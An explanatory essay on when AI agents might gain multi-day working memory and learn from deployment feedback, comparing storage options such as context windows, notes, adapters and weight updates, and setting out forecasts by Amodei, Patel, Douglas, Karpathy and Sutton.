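# How quickly AI agents could gain multi-day working memory and learn from deployment feedback

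## What a week of working memory and learning from deployment would mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a code editor. Some companies now let agents work for a day or more without supervision, mostly on software. As it works, an agent finds out many details, such as how the company names its files, which fix broke the build and what the customer dislikes. Most of this information is lost when the job ends, and the rest is kept as written notes.

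An agent with a working memory of several days could still use on Friday what it found out on Monday. An agent that learned from deployment, meaning from real use rather than from training by its developer, would do better next month because of how people responded to its work this month. Forecasts of when either ability will arrive range from 2026 to well into the 2030s, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

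### How developers make an agent, and why it then stops learning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that control how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights so that the correct token becomes a little more probable next time. The pretrained model has absorbed many facts and can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very good at completing a task from start to finish.

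Developers use reinforcement learning for that. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person who rates answers, or a program that runs tests on code or compares a mathematical answer with the known one. Work that a program can grade reliably is called a *verifiable domain*. It suits this kind of training very well, because grading takes little effort and the model can try again thousands of times. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, and that developers train their models extensively in this way.

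The rest of the agent is ordinary software. A *harness* around the model runs its tools, selects the text the model gets at each step, and saves files for later.

After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction to the problem from a news site about AI, points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights. There are decent reasons for keeping them fixed. If every conversation trained the model, hostile users could train it too, and Transformer gives the example of people turning it racist. Many updates, even well-meant ones, would probably erode what the model learned earlier. Safety testing would also be harder, because, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned, pre-release tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning after release. It is also often unclear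 what the model should learn from a particular job, since a customer who accepts a report without comment may have liked it or may not have read it.

### Where one correction could go

Suppose an agent keeps the books for a small firm. It moves an invoice to a later date to tidy up the cash flow, and the user replies, "Never move this client's invoices to the next quarter." That instruction, or its effect, could end up in four main places.

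A correction starts in the *context window*, the text that the model can attend to at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about two million tokens, or some 25 novels according to Transformer. While the correction is in the window, the agent will usually follow it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the agent's behaviour has changed although its weights have not. The correction helps only this user on this job, and its effect ends when the session closes, or sooner. Every token in the window takes up memory on the chips that run the model, so on a long job the harness will at some point replace the record with a shorter summary (*compaction*). If the summary says only "user gave feedback on invoice dates", the agent no longer has the rule.

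The agent can also save the correction to *external memory*, such as a file, a database entry, or a written procedure. Coding agents already do this with instruction files that the harness loads at the start of each session. A note lasts until somebody deletes it, even if the model changes, since the next model can read the same text. The weak point is retrieval, because the agent has to find the note whenever it is relevant, even when the user asks it to "smooth out the revenue" and never mentions invoices. The note benefits everyone with access to the file, which may be one user or the whole accounts department, but by default such notes aren't shared between customers.

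An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and Transformer compares the size of one to that of a short phone video. Once somebody has turned the correction into training examples and the adapter has been trained on them, the agent should follow the rule without looking anything up. The adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so the developer has to repeat the work when a better model comes out. It benefits everyone whose requests run through it, typically the staff of one firm. Transformer judges that adapters handle small updates well but larger changes of skill badly.

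Finally, the correction could change the *full weights*. If the firm has its own copy of a model, the change stays inside the firm, and a market for this kind of retraining has begun to form. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees. Its customers connect an openly available model to their own applications and collect data on its performance, which Trajectory's platform uses to retrain the model automatically. Harvey and Rogo use the platform to train models to analyse contracts and value businesses. If the weights belong to a model that millions of people use, the change reaches all of them and lasts until later training overwrites it.

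Putting the invoice rule into a public model would be a mistake, because other clients may want the opposite and one firm's bookkeeping doesn't belong there. The model should instead learn the general lesson behind the rule, perhaps that an agent should ask before it moves income between reporting periods. Inferring that lesson from the original remark is a good part of the difficulty.

Weights are also a poor place for exact details. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this with 41 scenarios of invented events, set between 2030 and 2035 so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. Inc. Russia reports that their method of updating weights, Synapse, brought the Llama 3.1 model to 73.67% accuracy on questions about these events, against 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. But the updated models sometimes got worse at reproducing exact figures,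 such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, and an ordinary search of an external database did better on those. An instruction such as "This client, never the next quarter" looks more like an exact detail of this kind than like the general story of the hurricane.

### What counts as continual learning

Lasting improvement during use is usually called *continual learning*. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats "lifelong" and "incremental" learning as other names for it, and says that developers typically design agents as static systems that cannot adapt over time.

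People disagree about whether an agent that saves notes to a file is learning. Transformer defines learning narrowly, as a model updating its weights. By that definition, an agent with notes is like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, draw the line more widely. On their definition an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. That part is more or less yes or no. How *effective* a continual learner it is comes in degrees, and an agent scores higher to the extent that it

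- undergoes such updates constantly,
- gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and
- does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

The updates can go to the weights, the context window, the external memory, the harness or the tools. In the bookkeeping case, somebody might add a check to the invoicing tool that rejects any date in the next quarter for this client. The agent as a whole would then stop making the mistake, even though the model had learned nothing in Transformer's sense.

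Subramani and colleagues define continual learning this broadly to stay close to how people already use the phrase, and to pick out a kind of learning that agents mostly lack today, wherever it is stored. They think a mixture of storage places is likely, because they expect different places to suit different lessons. They also treat persistence as a matter of degree. A lesson has to last only as long as it is useful, so a context that stayed coherent through a months-long task would count even if somebody erased the session afterwards. However, they think some parts of effective continual learning probably need weight updates, because models cope badly with many interrelated ideas held only in the context window. In their view, a note that a human writes for the agent also counts for less than one the agent writes itself, because human effort is slow and scarce.

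A definition this wide doesn't give a date. Coding agents with instruction files already meet it, though weakly, and it doesn't specify when the problem would count as solved. When the group showed an earlier wording to a handful of AI safety researchers, everyone who scored it gave it at least 5 out of 10, but one respondent objected that it was too loose to support a prediction. That objection seems right, and it is a good reason to forecast narrower things.

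*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. A human bookkeeper needs to hear the invoice rule only once, but training a model takes far more examples. For Synapse, the Georgia researchers had a second language model write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about the events before they began training. Examples are scarcer in deployment than in the laboratory, because a developer can reset a coding exercise and let the model try again but can't repeat a client's quarter.

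*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a developer trains a model on new data. The new training changes the weights that held the old skill, so an agent might get worse at tax as it learns one client's habits. Closing a session, by contrast, only returns the agent to where it started. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that large language models are no less prone to it. Some forgetting is harmless, though. One formal treatment defines continual learning as reinforcement learning in which an agent with limited computing power maximises its average reward over an endless stream of experience. Under that definition, forgetting matters only if it lowers later reward.

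### Three different weeks

"An agent that can work for a week" might describe three quite different achievements, and announcements often blur them.

One meaning of a week of work is a task that would take a person a week. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, uses this meaning. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so a week is a little under 40. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that lists its current measurements, states that the figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a week might take an agent a day. The parts of the task also have to depend on each other.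 A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

Running for a week by the clock is different from having a week of working memory. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that early in 2026 the chief executive of Cursor, a coding software company, announced that a swarm of agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) relays Cursor's description of how hundreds of agents ran at once. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Together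 the agents wrote trillions of tokens. The largest context windows of the time held one or two million, so no single agent can have had more than a small fraction of the week's work in its context. Presumably the code and the task lists provided the continuity.

Ordinary firms now report long runs too. An executive at Monks, an agency owned by S4 Capital, says some of its coding runs last 36 to 48 hours and sizable projects take several days, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Staff write the requirements before the run begins. But clock time alone is weak evidence of ability. Monks is also setting up social media agents that wait for an event, such as a post starting to do badly, before they act, so an agent could run all week and do only ten minutes of work.

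The remaining achievement is an agent that *remembers* last week, even if each job is short. An assistant that spends ten minutes a day on the accounts and still follows a correction from last Tuesday has this ability without having either of the others. METR's measure excludes it by design. The tasks are self-contained, and METR gives each agent six independent runs at every task, so nothing the agent works out on one run helps it on the next. The human times that set the scale also assume no experience with the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the work. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one week would therefore match a contractor's first week about half the time, but it could still perform like a first-week contractor after a year on the job.

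Products may soon combine long runs with memory. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays a report in Wired, describes a mode that OpenAI was testing in August 2026 for its coding agent, Codex. The agent would keep working until the user put it to sleep, set itself follow-up tasks across sessions, and use earlier interactions to decide what to do next. Such an agent could work for a week and remember some of the week before, but it would not necessarily get better at the work.

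### Four steps

It helps, then, to break the forecast into four steps and to ask for the evidence and the date of each.

1. Finishing week-long tasks. The agent completes coherent pieces of work that would take a skilled person about 40 hours, at a success rate that the forecaster names.
2. Holding the context of such a task. Late in the job the agent can still use what mattered at the start, either because it is in the context window or because the agent can find its notes, and nobody has to explain the project again.
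3. Improving from deployment feedback. The feedback may be a correction, a rating, an edit, a rejected piece of work or a measured result. The next similar job, in a new session, goes better because of it, and the agent's other work gets no worse.
4. Spreading beyond verifiable domains. Skill that the agent gained where a program could check the results carries over to work where no program can.

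These abilities need not arrive in this order. An agent could learn from feedback on ten-minute jobs long before it can finish a week-long one. Cursor's swarm suggests that on some large projects, dividing the work among agents can make up for each one's limited memory. Finishing depends more on remembering in work like METR's debugging example, where an agent that loses track of its failed repairs will probably repeat them.

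The fourth step affects how useful the others are outside software. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check. Monks is now trying to overcome this problem. Its coding agents test what they build against written requirements. It plans to use engagement data in the same way for social media and advertising, and expects client work to move more slowly. Engagement is a much less reliable check than a written requirement, because a post can draw a large audience and still embarrass the client.

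## The view that existing methods suffice within one to three years

Some forecasters think developers can get most of the way to all four steps by extending current methods, through reinforcement learning on more kinds of task, longer context windows and better notes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the fullest version of this view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei thinks agents may not need to learn on the job as people do, but he sees a good chance that developers will work out how to make them do so within a year or two anyway.

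### From mathematics contests to other work

Amodei starts from a belief he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever techniques matter little compared with a few inputs. These are computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that stays useful as training grows, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning. He also lists a couple of conditions that keep the arithmetic stable.

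Amodei's evidence is that reinforcement learning now improves models as regularly as pretraining did. Companies have published results on mathematics contests in which a model's score rises with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Amodei says Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for pretraining, so outsiders have to take the wider claim largely on trust. Each equal gain also takes more training than the last. If going from one unit of training to two adds five points, the next five points take two more units and the five after that take four.

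Amodei expects reinforcement learning to improve models on tasks beyond the ones they were trained on. Otherwise, higher scores would not matter much. He bases this expectation on the change he saw between GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other text. For GPT-2, the company used web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model began to generalize. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line, which nobody had trained it to do. He thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

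Patel had already objected, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that developers' spending is evidence against this view. Developers now pay companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this approach would be a dead end if a humanlike learner were close. Amodei answered that the environments only have to be varied enough for the model to pick up the skills they leave out, just as pretraining doesn't have to cover every sentence.

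The reply is coherent, but the analogy with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks. OpenAI only had to collect text from the web, which already covered almost everything people write about, whereas someone has to build each practice environment. These are much easier to build when a program can grade the result. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from work that can be verified to work that cannot, but he gave no figures, and the claim needs independent tests.

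### A week of reading in one window

Amodei admits that sample efficiency is a puzzle, since pretraining takes trillions of tokens and no human hears trillions of words. He suspects the comparison is slightly unfair, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a model starts as random numbers. Pretraining therefore has to provide some of what humans get from both evolution and schooling.

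In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025), Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, gave Patel another possible reason. He said that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that models are probably still smaller than brains. He compared a model of two trillion parameters, or weights, with the 30 to 300 trillion connections in a human brain, though he said he didn't know exactly how to convert one into the other. If he is right, scale alone should narrow some of the gap.

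Amodei says a trained model learns well from whatever is in its context window, much as humans learn on the job, though the learning is somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He says a million tokens "can be days of human learning", because a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. At 250 words a minute, reading a million words takes about 67 hours, or a little over eight working days, which is consistent with his estimate.

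But an agent's context window also holds every command it runs and every error message it gets back, so a fast agent could use up a million tokens in much less than a week. Someone who read full-time at the same speed through a six-month apprenticeship would cover about 15 million words, well beyond what the largest windows of early 2026 could hold.

Amodei thinks lengthening a model's context window is an engineering problem that needs no new research. A developer has to train the model on longer contexts and then have enough memory to run it. This memory holds the *KV cache*, the intermediate results that a standard model stores for every token in its window. Other things being equal, a window ten times as long needs a cache ten times as large for each user.

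Patel wasn't convinced. He said that context windows had grown from 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo but had then stayed in roughly the same range for two years, and that people found models coped worse with much longer contexts. Amodei, who said he no longer follows the details, suggested that models cope worse when a company trains them on short contexts and then offers long ones. Patel wondered whether training on longer contexts would mean fewer examples on the same budget, but they didn't pursue it. Some researchers consider the problem harder than Amodei does. One group, writing on NVIDIA's developer site, called scaling with context length "the most fundamental problem" in research on language models, though they too thought a basic solution might arrive in 2026.

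### What lasts after the session ends

A long context window doesn't help an agent with next month's work if the harness clears it before then. Amodei said little about this problem, but others who share his optimism have addressed it, mostly by storing information in text files.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that "skills and context" would give agents most of the memory and learning they need. Skills are procedures that an agent keeps in external memory. He expected it to be clear within the year that this approach was more than good enough. He thinks lessons trained into the weights would go out of date too quickly, because a better model comes out every few months. The researcher Daniel Paleka similarly recommends using a long context, putting all useful feedback in the agent's instruction file, and turning any section that grows too long into a skill.

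Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his mind that month because of what he saw on his own computer. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it searched his earlier projects for similar problems. It would write, for example, that he had run into trouble on an unrelated project two months earlier because a dataset needed a non-obvious preparation step before a certain tool could use it. It would then account for that step in the new plan. Software engineers learn such details over weeks or months, and Ball struggled to see why what Claude did shouldn't count as learning on the job.

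This is one user's account, and it comes from software work, where old projects leave detailed records. Still, the model used information from outside the current job, with no change to its weights and apparently without being told where to look. That is partial progress towards the third step, improving from deployment feedback. Ball describes the agent recalling a past technical problem, but he doesn't mention correcting the agent and finding that it retained the correction.

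Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, gave a more theoretical argument, also in February 2026. He thinks in-context learning is almost all an agent needs, because the KV cache makes a model behave as if its weights had changed. Amodei's house-price example shows how this can work in the simplest case.

Suppose the context lists houses of sizes x₁, x₂, … and prices y₁, y₂, …, and the model must predict the price of a new house of size x. An ordinary learning method might fit price = w·x by starting with w = 0 and taking one training step of size η to reduce the squared error. That step gives w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …), so the predicted price is η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)x.

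An attention layer is the part of the model that looks back over the context. A simplified one multiplies the new item by each stored item to measure how well they match, multiplies each result by the value stored with that item, and adds up the products. If the stored items are the sizes and the stored values are η times the prices, the total is ηy₁(x₁x) + ηy₂(x₂x) + …, which is the same price that one step of training produces, but no weights have changed. Real attention is more complicated, and the effect is gone once the harness clears the cache.

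Hammond expects attempts at continual learning to compress the cache into a small change to the weights after a session, and to check the new model against the old one. But he doubts there is much to gain from this while companies keep releasing smarter models every few months. He also likes that in-context learning avoids the privacy problems of a model trained on its users' data.

Several others support the general idea. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in his newsletter that scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the approach to building aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

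### Whether code is a special case

Most of the encouraging examples come from programming, and Patel pressed Amodei on how well they apply to other work. Amodei had observed that people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code. Patel suggested that AI progressed quickly at coding because a codebase is an external memory that programmers have already written. He didn't know how many other jobs have such a memory.

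Amodei argued that agents' reliance on the codebase supports his view. If an agent gets everything it needs by reading the codebase, it has done in its context window what takes a new employee six months of learning on the job.

Amodei seems right that reading can replace months of experience where somebody has written the experience down. That leaves Patel's question about other jobs open. In the bookkeeping example, the ledger might show that nobody had ever moved this client's invoices to the next quarter, but not that the client had forbidden it. Mowshowitz answers that people can write such things down and build up the record over time. That would work for the invoice rule, but it is less clear that it would work for a video editor's sense of what a particular host finds funny. Code also usually comes with tests, so an agent that has misread the codebase often finds out within minutes.

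Patel and Amodei also disagreed about how much coding agents help. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers working on code they already knew felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. A study of 2025 tools can't refute his account, but a 15–20% speed-up is modest compared with the claim that some engineers have stopped writing code.

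### What Amodei's probabilities refer to

Amodei gave Patel several forecasts in one conversation, and people can easily quote the confidence of one with the date of another.

| Forecast | Time from February 2026 | Amodei's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering from start to finish | One to two years | Near certain, barring major shocks |
| A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Ten years | 90% |
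| The same | One to three years | About 50/50, "a hunch" |
| A single model that learns on the job | One to two years | "A good chance" |
| Tasks that cannot be verified | No separate date | "Almost certain" there is a reliable path |

The "country of geniuses" is his name for a large number of AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners and can use any interface a person uses for digital work. Half of the 10% chance he leaves for being wrong covers disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half reflects his doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of CRISPR (the gene-editing method) or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects the reason to be that models mastered every verifiable task but transferred only part of that skill to work that is hard to check. He used the numbers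 loosely, and later in the conversation he put the ten-year forecast at 95% or even 99%.

None of the figures is a direct estimate for memory or for learning from feedback. Patel tried to get one by asking when he would have no preference between a human video editor who had worked with him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei replied that the "country of geniuses" would be able to do it, which he expected in one to three years. Such an AI would watch the old interviews, read the audience's reactions, study the history of edits and question the staff. But Patel's complaint was that models already did a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and he had no way to coach them up to nine. Amodei's forecast assumes that a capable enough model with enough to read won't need much coaching.

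Amodei's record on dates is mixed. Three years earlier he had predicted systems that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and Patel thinks he was right. In 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He maintains that this happened at Anthropic and some other places, but Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on much else, calls the prediction clearly wrong. Amodei is also not risking the company on the early date. He told Patel that buying computing power for the fastest scenario could bankrupt Anthropic if growth came a year late.

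### Forecasts that fall due in 2026

Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, made the boldest prediction. In the 2026 forecast episode of the podcast No Priors, recorded in December 2025, he said that continual learning would "probably" be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Retellings tend to drop the "probably". He didn't define "satisfying", and by Mowshowitz's standard good notes might already qualify. Patel would not accept notes as a solution. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he still described continual learning as a future development and denied that agents could do whole jobs by passing notes between sessions.

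Douglas had been more tentative in May 2025, when he and Bricken spoke to Patel. He thought learning on the job would *start* over the next year or two, and he left open whether text memory would be enough or developers would have to update the weights.

In the same conversation the two made forecasts about computer use, meaning an agent's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen. Computer use matters because Amodei names it as an obstacle to deployment, and because an agent must be able to open old files to learn from them. Patel (2025) later summarised their position as an expectation of reliable computer use, but Douglas's answers were more specific. He said that by May 2026 an agent would "totally" be able to book flights and apply three edits in a row in Photoshop. By the end of 2026, he said, it would "absolutely" be reliable at filling in receipts for company expense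 reports and would be able to flag items it was unsure about, though he thought the flagging somewhat tricky.

Douglas saw no fundamental difference between using a computer and writing software. Models can read a screen, and the main obstacle is that clicking through a website is slightly harder to grade than code. By February 2026 the trend supported his view. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. A 70% success rate is still too low for a model to handle expense claims without supervision.

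Patel also asked whether an agent could do his whole tax return by the end of 2026, including searching his inbox to decide which purchases were business expenses. Douglas said it could if someone at a lab cared enough to train a model on interpreting the tax code, and he had guessed that a task like this would take one person about a month. Patel took this to mean that models in late 2026 would still be unable to do tasks they hadn't been explicitly trained on. Douglas answered that people get their taxes wrong too. If each new kind of office work needs its own month of training, progress could still be quick, but it would depend much more on what the labs choose to work on than on the broad generalization that Amodei expects.

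## The view that learning on the job is missing and will take until the 2030s

In June 2025, before he pressed Amodei for a date, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI models can't learn a job by doing it, and he gave even odds of this changing by 2032. He dropped that late date in November 2026, but he still thinks the ability is missing. Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton and Steven Byrnes also think today's models lack it, and each has a different idea of what adding it would take.

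### What written instructions leave out

Patel published the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on the website of his show, the Dwarkesh Podcast, in 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is loosely an AI that can do almost any intellectual job a person can.) He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more trying to get models to help him produce the show by cleaning up automatic transcripts, choosing clips to post, and writing essays with him a passage at a time. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

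The score bothered Patel less than the model's failure to improve with practice. His human editors had become very good because they noticed small things and thought hard about what the audience liked. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving a student one attempt, sending her away at her first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel thinks no notes could be good enough, because a player learns by blowing, listening and adjusting.

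The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which start each session as fairly competent players. It is strongest for matters of taste, such as which thirty seconds of an interview people will want to share, because even a good editor might struggle to write down how to choose them.

Patel found that models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs. He then rewrote the passage himself and showed it to the model, and its suggestions became good, but it lost this feel for his style when the session ended. Compacting the session into a summary didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel expected summaries to do worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

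Patel therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken, who had said that AI could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because data on those tasks is easy to collect. Patel thought that if progress stalled completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected models to do many of the subtasks, but thought employers would also need people who build up an understanding of the firm.

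### Two bets at even odds

Patel gave two dates on which he would take a 50/50 bet.

- **2028.** An AI does the taxes of his small business from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It has to chase receipts on different websites, work out what is missing, email people for invoices, fill in the form and send it to the US tax authority.
- **2032.** An AI learns on the job as easily, naturally and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. An AI video editor, for example, would after six months have as deep and usable an understanding of his preferences, the channel and the audience as a human editor would.

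The 2028 bet covers the first two of the four steps, finishing a week-long task and retaining its context, and does not require learning from feedback. The 2032 bet covers the third step at full human level, and also the fourth because it applies to "any white-collar work". An agent that learned well from corrections in only half of all office jobs would not meet that standard, so 2032 is a date for a very demanding kind of continual learning.

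Patel based both dates on rough analogies. He thought computer use in mid-2025 was about where language had been with GPT-2, and that doing a firm's taxes would need the equivalent of GPT-4. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would strictly give 2029. He expected slow progress partly because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and partly because nobody has a record of computer use as large as the text of the web. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but chose 2032 because seven years is a long time, given that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

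He described his probabilities as very spread out. They are also lopsided, because he expected the chance of a breakthrough in any given year to fall after about 2030. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train leading models more than fourfold a year, and he didn't think chips, electricity or money would allow that to continue past then. If the breakthroughs didn't come by his dates, they might not come until the 2040s. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, roughly accepted the tax date but put flexible learning at the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research.

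### Training for every small task

Patel had objected to building practice environments for one skill after another before he raised the point with Amodei. In December 2025 he illustrated the objection with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the next small task will be different. In his view, it isn't worth building a training process for each task when a human assistant can learn it from a few remarks.

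Patel considered the reply that training a skill once at the developer may be cheaper than having every customer's agent learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but said that people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Others had told him that developers only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had occupied people for most of a century. He also pointed out that developers were paying to teach models skills that an AI researcher doesn't need, such as a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

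Developers' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected a humanlike learner in 2029 would still want to sell a good spreadsheet agent in 2026, if only to pay for the research. This objection doesn't apply to the macrophage example, which concerns what the job requires rather than what developers believe.

Patel expected continual learning to improve gradually. He predicted that in 2026 developers would release something they called continual learning, which would count as real progress, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. That puts human-level learning between 2030 and 2035, with his earlier date in the middle. In-context learning followed a similar path, with developers steadily improving it since GPT-3 showed that it was powerful.

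In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel also argues that agents have improved much more slowly at using a computer than at coding because a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but hard to practise placing one at scale. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and have them all try to add the same feature, but it can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can get round this by building copies of common websites, and Patel expects coding agents to do more of that work soon. But nobody can build a copy of an election or a court case. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to find out what made the difference.

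Models would have to learn such work from scarce real experience, which they get only once people are using them. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a developer's computing goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. He also thinks the lessons must eventually go into the weights, because a KV cache can't grow forever and because compressing experience helps a learner generalize.

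### How far Patel has changed his mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel brought his forecast forward by several years. Earlier that year, he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and he thinks 2027 is plausible. Rapid progress in mathematics persuaded him that AI could soon automate AI research too, a route he had found implausible eleven months earlier.

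The new forecast is compatible with the 2028 tax bet but makes 2032 seem late, since an AI that matched the best experts in every field ought to be able to edit his videos. It might do so without learning as an employee does, because it could be capable enough to need very little coaching, which is roughly Amodei's answer to him.

His diagnosis has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later that month, Patel answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. He said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' lack of learning abilities limits what they can do at work. He also said models are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics, he said, but "it can't be my video editor". By that test, no agent had yet learned the job. He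 moved his date because he now expects research to go much faster.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, challenged Patel's claim that the most valuable lessons appear only in deployment. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people little chance of competing with it.

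Some researchers still expect later dates. According to Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Full automation requires much more than learning from feedback, so 2040 is not his date for the third step. In a small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, five of the seven who answered gave continual learners a less than 50% chance of being widespread within three years, and one respondent expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

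### Karpathy, Sutton and Byrnes

In an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast titled "AGI is still a decade away", Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive. But he said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, couldn't use a computer and had no continual learning, and he thought it would take about a decade to fix all of this. His estimate covers all of these problems, so continual learning could come sooner. The OSWorld scores that Amodei cited show that computer use has already improved a good deal since then.

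Karpathy also has doubts about reinforcement learning, the main training method. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, has a section titled "RL Is Terrible". In its simplest form, reinforcement learning strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. A person who found the answer after two bad ideas would usually know which idea had worked.

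Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, thinks the foundation of an AI system should be learning from its own experience, rather than the human text most developers begin with. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they explained their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They argue that an agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate and needs constant updating, so a model with fixed weights will fall behind however much data it was trained on. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

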